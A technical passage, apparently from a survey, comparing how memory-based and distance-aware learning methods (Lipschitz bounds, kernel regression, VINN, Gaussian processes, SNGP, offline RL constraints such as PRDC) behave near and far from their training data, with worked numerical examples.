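A different assumption bounds the correct output itself. Suppose the true function changes by at most K per unit of distance, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If a memory stores the correct output y, the true value at distance d from it lies between y − K·d and y + K·d. The true value must lie within the intervals from all such memories.

For the memories (0, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) and K = 0.5, the first memory confines the true value at x = 1 to between 0 and 1. The second is 3 units away and allows values from −2 to 1, which doesn't narrow that range. At x = 10, the second memory is closer and confines the true value to between −3.5 and 2.5.

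| x | What the mixed model can output (λ = 0.5, L = 1) | Where the true value can lie (K = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 to 0.70 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.45 to 0.82 just below, −0.82 to 0.45 just above | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.70 to 0.09 | −1 to 0 |
| 10 | −0.98 to 0.93 | −3.5 to 2.5 |

At x = 2, one memory sets the lower limit and the other sets the upper limit, so the true value's range doesn't jump there as the mixed model's does. At x = 10, the mixed model's range is narrower than the true value's, but the width of the range doesn't measure the model's accuracy. The model can't output −3.5 even if that is the right answer.

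The upper and lower limits, as functions of x, are called the McShane-Whitney extensions. Both pass through the memories and change by at most K per unit, so either could be the true function, and the range can't be narrowed without further assumptions. Lipschitz interpolation predicts the midpoint of the range, which minimizes the largest possible error. The prediction is 0.5 at x = 1, with an error of at most 0.5, and −0.5 at x = 10, with an error of at most 3.

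The same assumption gives an error bound for distance-weighted mixing that doesn't require the expert to belong to the model class. The mixed output lies within (1 − w)(L + |a|) of the stored output a, and the true value lies within K·d of it, so

error ≤ (1 − w)(L + |a|) + K·d

At x = 1 this bound is 1.09. At λ = 0 it falls to K·d, or 0.5, rather than to 0. The bound is always smallest at λ = 0, which gives the pure nearest-neighbour predictor, because it assumes the worst possible network. Only measured performance can therefore justify including a network.

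The guarantee depends on K. If K is too large, the range is wider than necessary but still correct, and if it is too small, the range can exclude the true value. Sometimes a K that is too small makes the memories contradict each other, which shows the error. With K = 0.2, for example, the first memory requires the value at x = 2 to be at least 0.1 and the second requires it to be at most −0.1. With K = 0.3, the memories are consistent and give a narrow range of 0.2 to 0.4 at x = 1. But if the true function can change by 0.5 per unit, its value there might be 0, and the designer could not tell from the data that K was too small.

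Estimating K from the steepest change between stored pairs can give too low a value, since the function may be steeper between the memories. In the example, this estimate would be 0.25. Noise can make the estimate too high. If two memories 0.01 apart have outputs that differ by 0.05 because of measurement error, K has to be at least 5 to fit both, and the range at a distance of 1 extends at least 5 units either way. Widening every interval by a noise allowance avoids this. A function that jumps, such as the command to open or close a gripper, has no finite K.

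### Using memories to enforce outside knowledge

Sometimes a designer knows more about the true function than how fast it can change. For a car, the laws of motion give a rough prediction of the next position and speed. In *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) used memories to keep a network close to a reference model of this kind, M. Their networks predict how a system will change, given its current state and a control input. They cite earlier work in which a network trained on real driving data failed to predict that a stationary car with no throttle stays still.

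The memories in this method store no outputs. They divide the input space into cells, each of which contains the points closer to one memory than to any other. In each cell, Sridhar and colleagues sample inputs, run M on them, and record the lowest and highest results, Lo and Up. They then squash the network's raw output g(s) into that interval:

f(s) = Lo + S(g(s))·(Up − Lo)

where S is the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1. Any output f(s) thus lies between two values that M takes in the cell. If M is continuous, it must produce the same value as f(s) somewhere in that cell. And if M changes by at most K_M per unit of distance, M(s) can't differ from f(s) by more than K_M times the cell's diameter. For K_M = 2 and a cell 0.1 across, the network stays within 0.2 of M, whatever its weights. More memories give smaller cells and a tighter limit.

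Sampling may miss M's true extremes in a cell, which makes the interval too narrow. The guarantee still holds, because the network's output is a value that M takes in that cell. But the guarantee only covers a bounded input region, since the outermost cells would otherwise extend forever.

The constraint might also make the network less accurate. Sridhar and colleagues prove that if the unconstrained network is within ε of the truth everywhere, clipping it to the intervals leaves an error of at most 2ε plus a term proportional to the size of the largest cell. The proof assumes that M's interval in each cell lies inside the range of the network's outputs there, so M has to be roughly right. If M were off by 10 throughout a cell, the constraint would force the network to be off by nearly as much, however small the cell. The proof also covers only clipping, but the trained models use the sigmoid.

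Sridhar and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary network and with one trained by the augmented Lagrangian method, which penalises constraint violations during training. *HardNet* (2024), which builds algebraic constraints into a network, notes that penalties are easy to add but don't guarantee that the trained network will satisfy the constraint.

In a driving simulator, where M was a simple model of a steered vehicle, the method reduced the average violation on test inputs at or near rest by four orders of magnitude and the largest violation by three. Its error on ordinary driving data was similar to or slightly higher than the other networks'. When the vehicle started from rest with no control input, the other two networks predicted a large drift over 20 steps, while the constrained ones predicted little or none. For simulated drones, the method reduced violations by up to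 six orders of magnitude.

In a third experiment, the networks predicted a diabetic patient's blood glucose 25 minutes ahead from recent glucose, insulin and meals. M was a linear model in which more insulin always lowers the prediction. Sridhar and colleagues raised the insulin values in the test data and measured how much each network's glucose prediction rose when it should have fallen.

| Network | Largest violation | Average violation |
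|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Constrained, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Constrained, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The penalty made almost no difference. The constraint made the average violation about 500 times smaller but did not eliminate violations, because it guarantees that the network stays close to M, not that it obeys the insulin rule. A network within δ of M can still have its glucose prediction rise by up to 2δ when M's falls slightly. The designer of a dosing system would have to decide whether that margin is acceptable or add memories until it is.

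## Methods that hold the output to stored values or a default far from the data

Distance-weighted mixing relies more on the network as the input moves away from the memories. A builder who trusts the network least on distant inputs may instead want the output to stay within the range of stored values at any distance, or to return to a default chosen in advance. Several methods do one or the other, and most of them are older than the memory-consistent network.

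### Averages of stored outputs

Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the stored outputs:

f(x) = Σᵢ K(dᵢ)·yᵢ / Σᵢ K(dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from x to memory i, and yᵢ is the output stored with it. The kernel K is never negative and shrinks with distance, such as e^(−d²). *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997) compares the memories to springs that pull the prediction towards their own outputs, with stiffer springs for closer memories.

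Dividing by the sum turns the kernel values into weights wᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. Each term wᵢ·yᵢ lies between wᵢ·y_min and wᵢ·y_max, where y_min and y_max are the smallest and largest stored outputs. Adding up the terms gives

y_min ≤ f(x) ≤ y_max

This holds at any distance from the data. If the average includes only the nearest few memories, the prediction stays within the range of their outputs, which is usually narrower than the range of all stored outputs.

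Where the prediction falls within that range depends on how fast the kernel decays. The table shows this for the two memories from the earlier example, (0, 0.5) and (4, −0.5).

| Method | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, K = e^(−d²) | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Average, K = e^(−0.5d) | 0.23 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Average, K = 1/d² | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Local straight-line fit | 0.25 | −2 | −24.5 |

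As a query moves away from the data, the kernel e^(−d²) soon gives practically all the weight to the nearest memory, so the prediction approaches that memory's output. The kernel 1/d² gives the memories nearly equal weights, so the prediction approaches the plain average of the stored outputs. Atkeson and colleagues saw no clear evidence that the choice of kernel is critical, and that may well be true where data is plentiful, but far from the data it determines which of these values the model predicts.

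Averages are also biased near the edge of the data. With weights of e^(−0.5d), the prediction at x = 0 is 0.38, but the stored value there is 0.5. Locally weighted regression reduces this bias by fitting a new line or plane for each query, giving more weight to errors at nearby examples. Atkeson and colleagues point out that it reproduces a straight line exactly, however the data points are distributed.

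For the same reason, it loses the bound. At x = 10, the line through the two memories has reached −2. The prediction is still a weighted sum of the stored outputs, with weights that add up to 1, but the weights are −1.5 and 2.5, and the proof fails because one of them is negative. A builder who wants the better fit near the data can restore the bound by clipping the result to the range of the neighbours' outputs.

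The method has a long history in robotics. Atkeson and Schaal (1995), in *Memory-based neural networks for robot learning*, used it to teach a robot a difficult juggling task. Its main cost is that the system has to keep the data and fit a new model for every query. It also needs a rule for regions without data. A kernel that drops to zero at a fixed radius gives 0/0 outside it. Ridge regression, which Atkeson and colleagues recommend when nearby data is scarce, adds a small pull towards preset parameters. For a plain average, this amounts to

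f(x) = (Σᵢ K(dᵢ)·yᵢ + ρ·b) / (Σᵢ K(dᵢ) + ρ)

where b is a default output and ρ is a small positive number. With K = e^(−0.5d), b = 0 and ρ = 0.01, the example's prediction is −0.32 at x = 10 and −0.01 at x = 20. One extra term has turned a method that repeats stored values into one that returns to a default.

VINN (visual imitation through nearest neighbours) applies the plain average to camera images. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, trained an image encoder on the demonstration frames without using the actions. At run time, VINN encodes the current image, finds the frames with the closest encodings and averages their actions with weights proportional to e^(−dᵢ). With 71 demonstrations, a robot opened cabinet doors in 80 percent of 30 attempts on cabinets from the training data.

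These weights depend only on the differences between the distances. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3 get the same weights as neighbours at 101, 102 and 103, because the common factor e^(−100) cancels. VINN therefore acts on an unfamiliar image just as it would on a familiar one. When Pari and colleagues covered the signs and the handle on one cabinet, the robot still opened it in 7 of 10 attempts. When they also covered both bins, it failed every time, although each component of its average motion was still within the demonstrated range.

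Averaging correct motions can also produce a wrong one. In the hammering recordings described earlier, averaging a motion above the bolt with one below it could send the hammer into the bolt. Using fewer neighbours makes this less likely but makes the motion less smooth, and Pari and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond 20 neighbours. Encoding each image took 0.074 seconds and the search took another 0.038, which allows about nine decisions a second. The time a simple search takes grows in proportion to the number of stored frames.

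Precise tasks seem to need actions that averaging the recorded ones doesn't produce. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that a VINN-style average of five neighbours succeeded only 12 percent of the time on Tool-Hang, a task with demanding contact, far less often than trained policies. *Geometry-aware Policy Imitation* (2025) measures the distance to each whole demonstration, computes one action from each, and mixes the actions from the best few. Before mixing, it scales the recorded actions by a factor that depends on distance, so the bound above no longer holds automatically.

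An agent can also average estimates of future reward. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of demonstrations, Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted. In *Neural Episodic Control*, Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017) built a game-playing agent with a separate memory for each action, each holding up to 500,000 estimates of Q. A network turns the screen image into a key, and the agent averages the estimates stored with the 50 nearest keys in each memory. It usually takes the action with the highest average.

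Pritzel and colleagues chose the kernel 1/(d² + 0.001) because a Gaussian would put nearly all the weight on one memory when every neighbour is far away. For two neighbours at distances d = 10 and d = 11, their kernel splits the weight 55 to 45, while the Gaussian e^(−d²) gives the farther one less than a billionth. The agent's estimate for an unfamiliar screen is therefore close to an even average of 50 stored estimates, which makes it less dependent on a single memory that may be irrelevant.

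The agent learned much faster at first than those that stored everything in network weights. After a million frames, its median score across 57 Atari games was 16.7 percent of human level, while none of the five network-based agents exceeded 0.4 percent. By 40 million frames, the best network-based agent had overtaken it, by 89.0 to 83.3 percent. The memories take up a lot of space, and the values in them are estimates. Each combines up to 100 steps of actual rewards with the agent's own estimate of what follows. An average of these values can't exceed the largest one, but the largest may be too high. According to *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025), later research has concentrated on how such agents represent states, and the paper's own agent uses a language model to add semantic detail.

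### Learned memories inside a network

A network can also learn what its memories contain. In the discrete key-value bottleneck, a codebook pairs keys, which are points in a feature space, with learned values. Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, place 256 such codebooks behind a pretrained image encoder. The model processes an image as follows:

1. The encoder turns the image into a feature vector, and fixed random projections turn that vector into 256 short ones, one per codebook.
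2. Each short vector snaps to the nearest key in its codebook.
3. The model fetches the value stored with each key, which is a list of scores with one number per class.
4. It averages the 256 lists and converts the result to probabilities with a softmax.

Träuble and colleagues place the keys using unlabelled images and then freeze them, so training on the actual task changes only the values.

The last step before the softmax is an average, so the score for each class stays within the range of the numbers stored for it, however strange the image is. A designer can look up those numbers after training. If they all lie between −2 and 2 and there are ten classes, for example, the model can never give any class a probability above 86 percent. The output also stays exactly the same as long as no vector snaps to a different key. Träuble and colleagues use this to prove that a shift in the inputs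 adds nothing to their error bound if every shifted input keeps its keys. An input that moves far enough to change keys gets different values, which may not suit it.

Träuble and colleagues wanted to stop a network from forgetting old classes while it learns new ones. When the training data contained only two of ten image classes at a time, their bottleneck reached 77.3 percent accuracy with one encoder, compared with 71 percent for the only earlier method they considered applicable. These tests don't measure how good the answers are for inputs far from the training data. With 4,096 pairs in each codebook, the model stores about 25 million numbers. Träuble and colleagues also acknowledge a slight loss of accuracy when all classes are available at once.

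The number of dimensions in each key also matters. With too few, unrelated inputs share keys, and with too many, the keys no longer cover the feature space. Keys with 8 to 12 dimensions gave the best results. *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (2024) found the same range for text classification.

Standard attention layers, which let a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, do not offer the same guarantee. They also compute an average with non-negative weights that add up to 1, but they compute the vectors being averaged from the current input, so the range of those vectors changes with the input. A skip connection then adds the layer's input to its output, which bypasses the average.

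Even without a skip connection, a fixed memory isn't enough to hold the output to stored values if more layers follow. Suppose the memory holds the codes 0 and 1, and the later layers compute 40v(1 − v) from the average v. They return 0 for both codes but 10 for an average of 0.5. A continuous function of v has a maximum between 0 and 1, but it depends on the trained weights and may be far above the output for either code alone. Policies that receive a retrieved example only as an extra input, such as the one by Macesanu and colleagues, lack a bound for similar reasons.

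The guarantee holds when the average is the last step, as it is in the bottleneck and in nearest-neighbour language models, which average probabilities. Snapping to keys helps with a single codebook even if a trained decoder follows, because a designer can run the decoder on every value and list the results. With 256 codebooks there are 4,096²⁵⁶ combinations, too many to check.

### Returning to a default

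All the methods so far, except the average with a ridge term, answer a distant query with something from memory. A Gaussian process returns to a default instead. It treats the unknown function as random, with a prior mean that serves as the default (usually 0) and a kernel k(x, x′) that describes how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. Given training inputs X and outputs y, it predicts

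m(x) = k(x, X)·(K + s²I)⁻¹·y

K is now the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, s² is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Each prediction comes with a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

With the single memory (0, 0.5), the kernel e^(−d²/2) and s² = 0.1, the formula reduces to m(x) = e^(−x²/2) × 0.5/1.1.

| x | Prediction | Variance |
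|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

For any number of memories, the prediction is a sum of terms αᵢ·k(dᵢ), where the coefficients α = (K + s²I)⁻¹·y don't depend on x. If the kernel depends only on distance and shrinks with it, no term's kernel value can exceed k(d), where d is the distance to the nearest memory. Therefore

|m(x)| ≤ k(d)·Σᵢ|αᵢ|

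This limit narrows as distance from the data grows, whereas the cones of distance-weighted mixing widen. The limit requires a kernel that decays to zero, so it would not hold for a periodic kernel.

Closer to the data, the prediction can leave the range of the stored outputs because some αᵢ may be negative. With noise-free memories at (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), it keeps rising past the second memory to about 0.80 near x = 1.15, then falls back towards 0. The αᵢ become large, as they do here, when nearby memories have different outputs and the assumed noise is small.

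The default must also be a sensible action. Zero is fine for a steering angle on a straight road, but zero torque may let a robot arm drop what it is holding. A designer can use a simple hand-written controller as the prior mean and fit the Gaussian process to the differences between the recorded actions and the controller's. Far from the data, the robot then follows the controller.

Exact computation needs much more memory and time as the dataset grows. The matrix K has 25 million entries for 5,000 examples and a trillion for a million, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Distances between raw images are also often meaningless. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes a common solution to this problem, which is to replace a network's last layer with a Gaussian process that works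 on the learned features.

This only helps if the features keep distant inputs apart. A network could map an unfamiliar image to almost the same features as a training image, and the last layer could not tell the difference. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), addresses this by limiting how strongly each layer can stretch its input. Many networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If two inputs' corrections never differ by more than a fraction c < 1 of the distance between the inputs, the triangle inequality gives

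(1 − c)·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖

so a block can't merge two distant inputs. The guarantee weakens with depth, though. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000. Preserving distances between inputs isn't always desirable either, since, as *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes, they may not be semantically meaningful when there are many dimensions.

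SNGP also replaces the exact Gaussian process with an approximation that needs less computation. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the average class scores as B·φ(x), where B contains trained weights and φ(x) consists of cosines of random combinations of the features. Cosines keep oscillating however far the input is from the data, so the scores don't settle at exactly 0 as they would in the exact process, although many random cosines largely cancel out.

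SNGP normally shrinks the scores when their variance is high, which moves the probabilities towards equality. A common formula divides each score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance. For two classes, a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98 percent when v is 0, 86 percent when v is 10 and 65 percent when v is 100.

The 2022 version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, presents SNGP as a simple baseline that requires few changes to ordinary training. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP calibrates its confidence and detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as an ensemble of several networks, with little more computation than running a single network. SNGP doesn't capture disagreement between the solutions that separate training runs might reach.

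Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), another method from 2020, learns one centre per class in the feature space. It scores each class by e^(−r²/2h²), where r is the distance from the input's features to that centre and h is a fixed scale. All scores approach 0 when the features are far from every centre. DUQ and SNGP both reduce a classifier's confidence in unfamiliar regions. Neither supplies a safe action, so a controller still needs a rule for what to do when confidence is low.

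One such rule is to refuse to answer when the input is too far from the stored examples and let a fallback take over, such as a human or an emergency stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) measures this distance in a trained network's feature space. The method scales all feature vectors to length 1 and accepts an input if its distance to the k-th nearest training example is below a threshold, according to a later revision of *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

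Refusal limits how far from the stored examples the model has to answer, which makes some of the earlier bounds more useful. If the true function changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and the model refuses beyond a distance of 0.2, any nearest-neighbour prediction it gives is off by at most 0.1, assuming the stored outputs are correct. However, the model will also refuse some familiar inputs. If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs would interrupt it every two seconds on average. To reduce that to once every 100 seconds, the threshold would have to accept 99.9 percent.

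Scaling the features to length 1 also discards information about how far an input is from the training data. Far from that data, a ReLU network's features grow along straight lines, so their direction becomes nearly constant while their length keeps increasing. The scaled distance then levels off, and an input a thousand times further out may look no more unusual than one moderately far away. A builder who expects such inputs could also check the raw input, for example by testing whether every joint angle is within its recorded range.

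### Offline reinforcement learning and unseen actions

An action can be unfamiliar even in a familiar state. This causes particular trouble in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards and can't try anything for itself. It typically trains a network to estimate Q(s, a) by matching the target

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action that the current policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The record may contain no example of that action in that state, so the network has to extrapolate.

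Training pushes the policy towards whichever actions have the highest estimates, so the errors don't average out. Suppose ten unseen actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average. This overestimate enters the target for the preceding state, and the error then spreads to earlier states. An online agent would try the action and could then correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't collect the data to do so.

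Averaging stored estimates, as in Neural Episodic Control, would at least limit how high this spiral can push them, whereas a neural network has no such limit. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, estimates that start at or below 100 never exceed 100, because the largest possible target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Most offline methods keep the network and discourage unseen actions. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) distinguishes between methods that change how the agent learns its estimates and methods that hold the policy close to the recorded actions. TD3+BC, a simple example of the second kind, penalises the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one.

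BCQ, from 2019, was one of the first methods of this second kind. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes BCQ as training a generative model of the recorded actions and then learning a policy that resembles this model, so the model's errors carry over to the policy. Even after training, the policy samples candidate actions from the model, adjusts each one within a small limit and takes the one with the highest estimated value. DOGE, from 2022, learns a function that estimates how far an action is from the data in a given state, and uses it to restrict the policy. Ran and colleagues object that such methods compare the policy's action with those recorded in the same state, so poor recorded actions limit the policy.

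Their own method, PRDC, pulls the policy towards the nearest recorded pair of a state and an action, even if the state is a different one. It defines the distance from a pair (s, a) to the dataset as

D_β(s, a) = min over recorded pairs (ŝ, â) of √(β²‖s − ŝ‖² + ‖a − â‖²)

and trains the policy to minimise

D_β(s, π(s)) − c·Q(s, π(s))

averaged over the recorded states. The first term pulls the action towards the data, and the second rewards a high estimated value. The factor c is inversely proportional to the average size of the estimates, so multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the balance.

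The state weight β sets how much differences between states count relative to differences between actions. Ran and colleagues illustrate its effect with a row of 102 cells that an agent has to cross from left to right. Actions range from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the hardest dataset, the recorded action is always −1 in even-numbered states and is −1 in 99 percent of cases in odd-numbered states.

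If the agent is in an even-numbered state and its policy currently outputs a, the recorded −1 in the same state is at a distance of 1 + a. The nearest +1, in the neighbouring state, is at a distance of √(β² + (1 − a)²), which is smaller if a > β²/4. With β = 1, the data therefore pulls the agent to the right once the estimated values have raised a above 0.25. With β = 2 or more, this never happens. The 99-to-1 majority has no influence because only the nearest pair counts. PRDC learned to go right everywhere on this dataset. TD3+BC failed on it, and had already failed on an easier dataset, where it learned to go left everywhere.

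As β approaches 0, the state stops mattering, and any action in the record counts as familiar. Braking would then be as acceptable on an empty motorway as at a red light. As β grows without limit, PRDC turns into ordinary imitation. On a simulated hopping robot, values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did not. When the states are camera images, the differences between them dominate the distance, which also leads to imitation unless the designer compresses the images first.

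Ran and colleagues report the best average score on 13 of 18 standard tasks. The table gives a few of their results, with the other methods' scores taken from earlier papers.

| Task | BCQ | TD3+BC | DOGE | PRDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium-quality data | 56.7 | 59.3 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| Running robot, medium-quality data | 47.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Walking robot, random data | 6.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
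| Medium-sized maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

PRDC's advantage over DOGE is large for the running robot but small for the hopping robot and the maze. No method in the table performed well on random data from the walking robot.

Ran and colleagues also prove that the value of the policy's action differs from the value of the action the recorded behaviour would choose by at most ((K_μ + 2)/β + 1)·K_Q·ε. K_μ limits how fast the recorded behaviour can change, K_Q limits how fast the value estimates can change, and ε is the largest distance D_β between the policy's choice and the dataset in any state. With K_μ = 1, K_Q = 10, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 2.5.

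The weak point is ε, because training reduces the average distance over the recorded states, not the largest distance over all states. After training, the policy is an ordinary network that no longer looks up the data, so it extrapolates in unfamiliar states like any other network. PRDC therefore needs a second constraint to give a guarantee at run time. But the policy runs as fast as an ordinary one, because the search for neighbours slows only training. On the hopping task, an efficient index kept training faster than that of a common competitor.

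Pulling the policy towards an average of several neighbours' actions, like the one VINN computes, didn't improve PRDC's results and sometimes made them worse, perhaps because some of those actions were poor. VINN can average more safely because its demonstrations all come from people doing the task properly. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies similar constraints, and *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* adapts the strength of the constraint to each state.

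### What governs the output near and far

The table sets these methods beside distance-weighted mixing.

| Method | Near the data | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-weighted mixing | Nearest stored output | Network, within the limit L |
| Kernel regression | Nearby stored outputs | A mixture of stored outputs that depends on the kernel |
| Locally weighted regression | Line or plane through nearby examples | The same line or plane, extended without limit |
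| VINN | Actions from the most similar frames | Actions from the most similar frames, however dissimilar |
| Neural Episodic Control | Estimates from similar states | Almost even average of 50 stored estimates |
| Key-value bottleneck | Values of the nearest keys | Values of the nearest keys, at any distance |
| Gaussian process | Smoothed training outputs | Prior mean |
| SNGP | Trained features and class scores | Scores shrunk towards equal probabilities |
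| DUQ | Nearest class centre | Scores close to 0 for every class |
| Refusal beyond a threshold | The unconstrained model | The fallback |
| BCQ | Slightly adjusted actions from its model of the recorded ones | Slightly adjusted actions from the same model, which is now extrapolating |
| DOGE and PRDC | A policy trained to stay close to recorded actions | The same network, with no constraint at run time |

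## Choosing the stored examples, the distance and the decay rate

Someone building a policy with distance-weighted mixing has to decide what to store, how to measure the distance d, how fast the memories should lose influence, and how to train the network. It makes sense to make these decisions in that order because each affects the next. For example, storing more memories shortens the distances, and changing the distance measure changes the effect of a given decay rate λ.

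### What to store

The simplest codebook holds every recorded step. REGENT and RICL work this way for a new task, where they have only a few demonstrations. For the memory-consistent network, Sridhar and colleagues stored about a tenth of the data. They chose it with neural gas, an algorithm that spreads a limited number of points, called nodes, over a dataset. *StreamSoNG* (2020) describes the basic version, which repeats three steps:

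1. Pick a recorded state x at random.
2. Rank the nodes by their distance to x, so that the closest has rank k = 1.
3. Move every node towards x by a fraction that shrinks with its rank:

p_k ← p_k + ε·e^(−k/r)·(x − p_k)

Here ε sets the step size and r sets how far down the ranking the pull reaches. (Papers on neural gas usually write r as λ, but it is unrelated to the decay rate.) For example, suppose the nodes are at 8, 5 and 0, the state is x = 10, ε = 0.5 and r = 1. The nodes then move 18, 7 and 2 percent of the way to x, to about 8.37, 5.34 and 0.25. After many repetitions, the nodes settle where the sum of squared distances from the states to their nearest nodes is small.

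Ranking thousands of nodes at every step is slow. According to *A Growing Self-Organizing Network for Reconstructing Curves and Surfaces* (2008), a variant called growing neural gas avoids the ranking by moving only the closest node and the nodes linked to it. *Approximate spectral clustering using both reference vectors and topology of the network* (2020) and *Automatic Classification using Self-Organising Neural Networks in Astrophysical Experiments* describe how it works:

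1. Place two linked nodes at randomly chosen states.
2. Pick a state at random and find its closest and second-closest nodes.
3. Link these two nodes if they aren't linked already, and add the state's squared distance to the closest node's error total.
4. Move the closest node towards the state, and its linked neighbours by a smaller fraction.
5. Delete links that have gone unrefreshed for too long, along with any node that has no links left.
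6. After a fixed number of repetitions, insert a new node between the node with the largest error total and one of its neighbours.

Sridhar and colleagues used an incremental version that passed through the data ten times while the number of nodes grew from 2.5 to 10 percent of the dataset.

A node is roughly an average of nearby states, so the expert may never have visited it, and there is no recorded action to store with it. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a node could lie inside the obstacle. Sridhar and colleagues therefore replace each node with the closest recorded state and store the action the expert took there. Two nodes can have the same closest state, so the codebook may be slightly smaller than planned.

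In tests with 2.5 to 80 percent of the data in the codebook, returns were highest at about 10 to 20 percent and fell beyond that towards those of a pure nearest-neighbour policy. The theoretical bound on lost reward can only improve as memories are added, so it doesn't predict this decline. A likely reason is that the network learns nothing from the memories. With 80 percent of 5,000 recorded steps in the codebook, only 1,000 are left to train the network, and most of those probably lie close to a memory.

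A percentage is only a rough guide. Ten percent meant about 500 memories for the human demonstrations of each robot-hand task but 100,000 for the large datasets from a trained policy. A builder could instead plot the typical distance from held-out states to their nearest memory as the codebook grows, and stop adding memories when the curve flattens. No selection method can make up for too few demonstrations. When Sridhar and colleagues gave RICL only 5 demonstrations of moving a plate, it started to behave like the original model without retrieval, and in one run it moved an apple instead. They concluded that RICL needs at least 10 demonstrations.

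Randomly chosen memories gave significantly lower returns than memories chosen by neural gas. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of the neural-gas memories, which shortens the distance to the most isolated state. That is plausible, but the comparison measured returns, not distances. If a driver corrected a skid in only ten states, a random tenth of the data has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. Neural gas is less likely to miss them if they lie far from the other states, because it reduces the sum of squared distances between states and memories, and a few distant states add a lot to that sum.

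However, the guarantee depends on the largest distance from a recorded state to its nearest memory, which neural gas does not minimise. A simple alternative is to start with one example and keep adding the one whose nearest memory is farthest away. The largest distance is then at most twice the smallest value possible with that number of memories. This method picks out sensor glitches and failed demonstrations first, so the data needs cleaning beforehand.

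Search time is rarely a reason to keep the codebook small. Sridhar and colleagues report that a graphics processor can search all the memories in under a millisecond. After a full search for the first state, the program can also use the links between nodes to check only memories within one to four links of the previous nearest one. This is fast, but it can miss the true nearest memory if the state changes suddenly, for example when someone bumps the robot. The program would then overestimate d and loosen the constraint just when the state is unusual. For REGENT, Sridhar and colleagues measured 2 to 8 milliseconds for retrieval, depending on the number of demonstrations, and about 8 milliseconds to run the network.

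### How to measure distance

For a robot whose state is a list of numbers, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance after standardising each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the distance depends on the units. If a joint angle typically varies by 0.5 radians and an object's position by 0.05 metres, a typical difference in angle adds a hundred times as much to the squared distance as a typical difference in position. If position were measured in millimetres, it would count more than the angle.

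Standardising gives every coordinate the same influence on the distance, whether or not it matters for the action. It magnifies the noise of a sensor that barely changes in the demonstrations. The position of a goal may be just three coordinates out of forty, and so have little influence on the distance. In the robot-hand tasks, the state included the goal, such as the target orientation of a pen, so states with different goals were at least some distance apart. A builder who knows that a coordinate is decisive can multiply it by a factor greater than 1.

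Pixel-by-pixel distances between images mostly reflect lighting and background, so most systems compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image.

| System | Input for retrieval | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-consistent network, robot hand | Standardised state vector | Euclidean |
| Memory-consistent network, driving | 512 numbers from a ResNet34 previously used for simulated driving | Euclidean |
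| REGENT, Atari games | 512 numbers from a ResNet18 trained on ordinary photographs | Euclidean |
| REGENT, ProcGen games | Raw image | Structural similarity |
| RICL | DINOv2 features of the overhead camera image | Euclidean |

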